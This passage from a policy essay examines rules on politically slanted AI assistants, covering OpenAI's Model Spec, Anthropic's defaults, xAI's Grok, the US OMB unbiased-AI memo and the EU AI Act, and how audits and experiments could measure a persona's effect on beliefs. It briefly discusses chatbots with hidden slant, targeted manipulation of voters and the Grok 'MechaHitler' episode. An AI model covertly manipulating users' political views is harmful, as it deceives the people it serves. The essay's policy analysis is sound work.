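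These objections are better arguments for placing conditions on partisan assistants than for banning them. A ban would require someone to define neutrality for every product, and it would give operators that now advertise their politics a reason to hide them. A hidden slant is likely to persuade opponents more than an advertised one, and it can reach people who never wanted a political assistant.

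### Company and government rules

OpenAI treats its own products differently from its customers' products. Under its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets rules for model behaviour, customisation of ChatGPT can't override any rule above the lowest level, which OpenAI calls guidelines. OpenAI encourages developers who use its interface to follow the same commitments but doesn't require them to. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists an objective point of view as a default that users can change. A separate rule bars targeted manipulation of political views. Together, these rules seem to allow an openly conservative news assistant but not a tool that picks arguments to exploit individual voters.

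Anthropic also lets operators turn off its default of balanced treatment. Timoneda's audit measured how models treat users whose politics they have inferred, and he notes that neither OpenAI's rules nor Anthropic's post on even-handedness covers how models should behave in this situation.

Businesses can use Grok through xAI's developer interface without the company's editorial instructions and attach other system prompts. xAI publishes its own prompts for Grok, but the "MechaHitler" episode showed that the public record was incomplete.

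*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires the AI models the US government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The memo implements Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI", which, as Brookings points out, treats ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological.

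Hall reads that exception as permission for a slant that users can see. But the same paragraph calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools", so it is unclear whether an agency could buy an openly partisan assistant. The word "intentionally" is also a problem, because an auditor can show that a model favours one party but can't tell from its answers whether the developer meant it to.

The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) says agencies must include the two principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models. The memo has applied since March 11, 2026, and lapses on December 11, 2027, unless the budget office acts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

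The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* describes the memo as an order to measure and disclose political bias. The minimum paperwork listed in GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* is less demanding: a usage policy, documentation of the model or its data, resources for users and a way for them to give feedback. These requirements don't apply to a chatbot that Gab offers to the public.

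The European Union's AI Act requires that people be told they are talking to an AI, but this duty does not cover the chatbot's political outlook. According to Timoneda, the Act's rules for general-purpose models address transparency and systemic risk, not political content. The Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings heavier duties, but an operator that sells its chatbot as a news assistant could argue that it does not intend to influence votes.

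### What tests of answers leave out

Even a complete audit of Beacon's answers would not show whether Beacon changed anyone's mind, because researchers have to study people to measure effects on belief. Two assistants with the same slant could have different effects if one attracts committed conservatives who ask about recipes and the other attracts undecided voters who ask about candidates.

Operators could help auditors without sharing private conversations. They could publish how many people use the assistant, how many stay, and what share of conversations touches on politics, as Anthropic has done for Claude. They could also report whether they train the model on users' feedback and how that feedback divides by party, which would help researchers look for a loop in which the audience and the chatbot reinforce each other's politics.

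Measuring Beacon's effect on beliefs would require an experiment like the one suggested for Arya, in which a random half of the participants use the same model without the persona. The operator could invite new users, who have already chosen the product, and survey them at the start and again months later. To have an even chance of detecting a shift as small as the 0.034 SD in the universal basic income experiment, the experiment would need about 6,600 people in each group, though adjusting for the first survey's results would reduce that number. A large company could easily recruit that many people, but a fringe assistant might not have enough users.

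An operator has little commercial reason to run such a study, since it could show either that the product manipulates people or that it has no influence. Researchers can do part of the work without the operator's permission by recruiting users and recording answers through their accounts, as the Princeton team did with ChatGPT. They can't switch off the operator's instructions through those accounts, so they would know what the users read but not what the persona had added.
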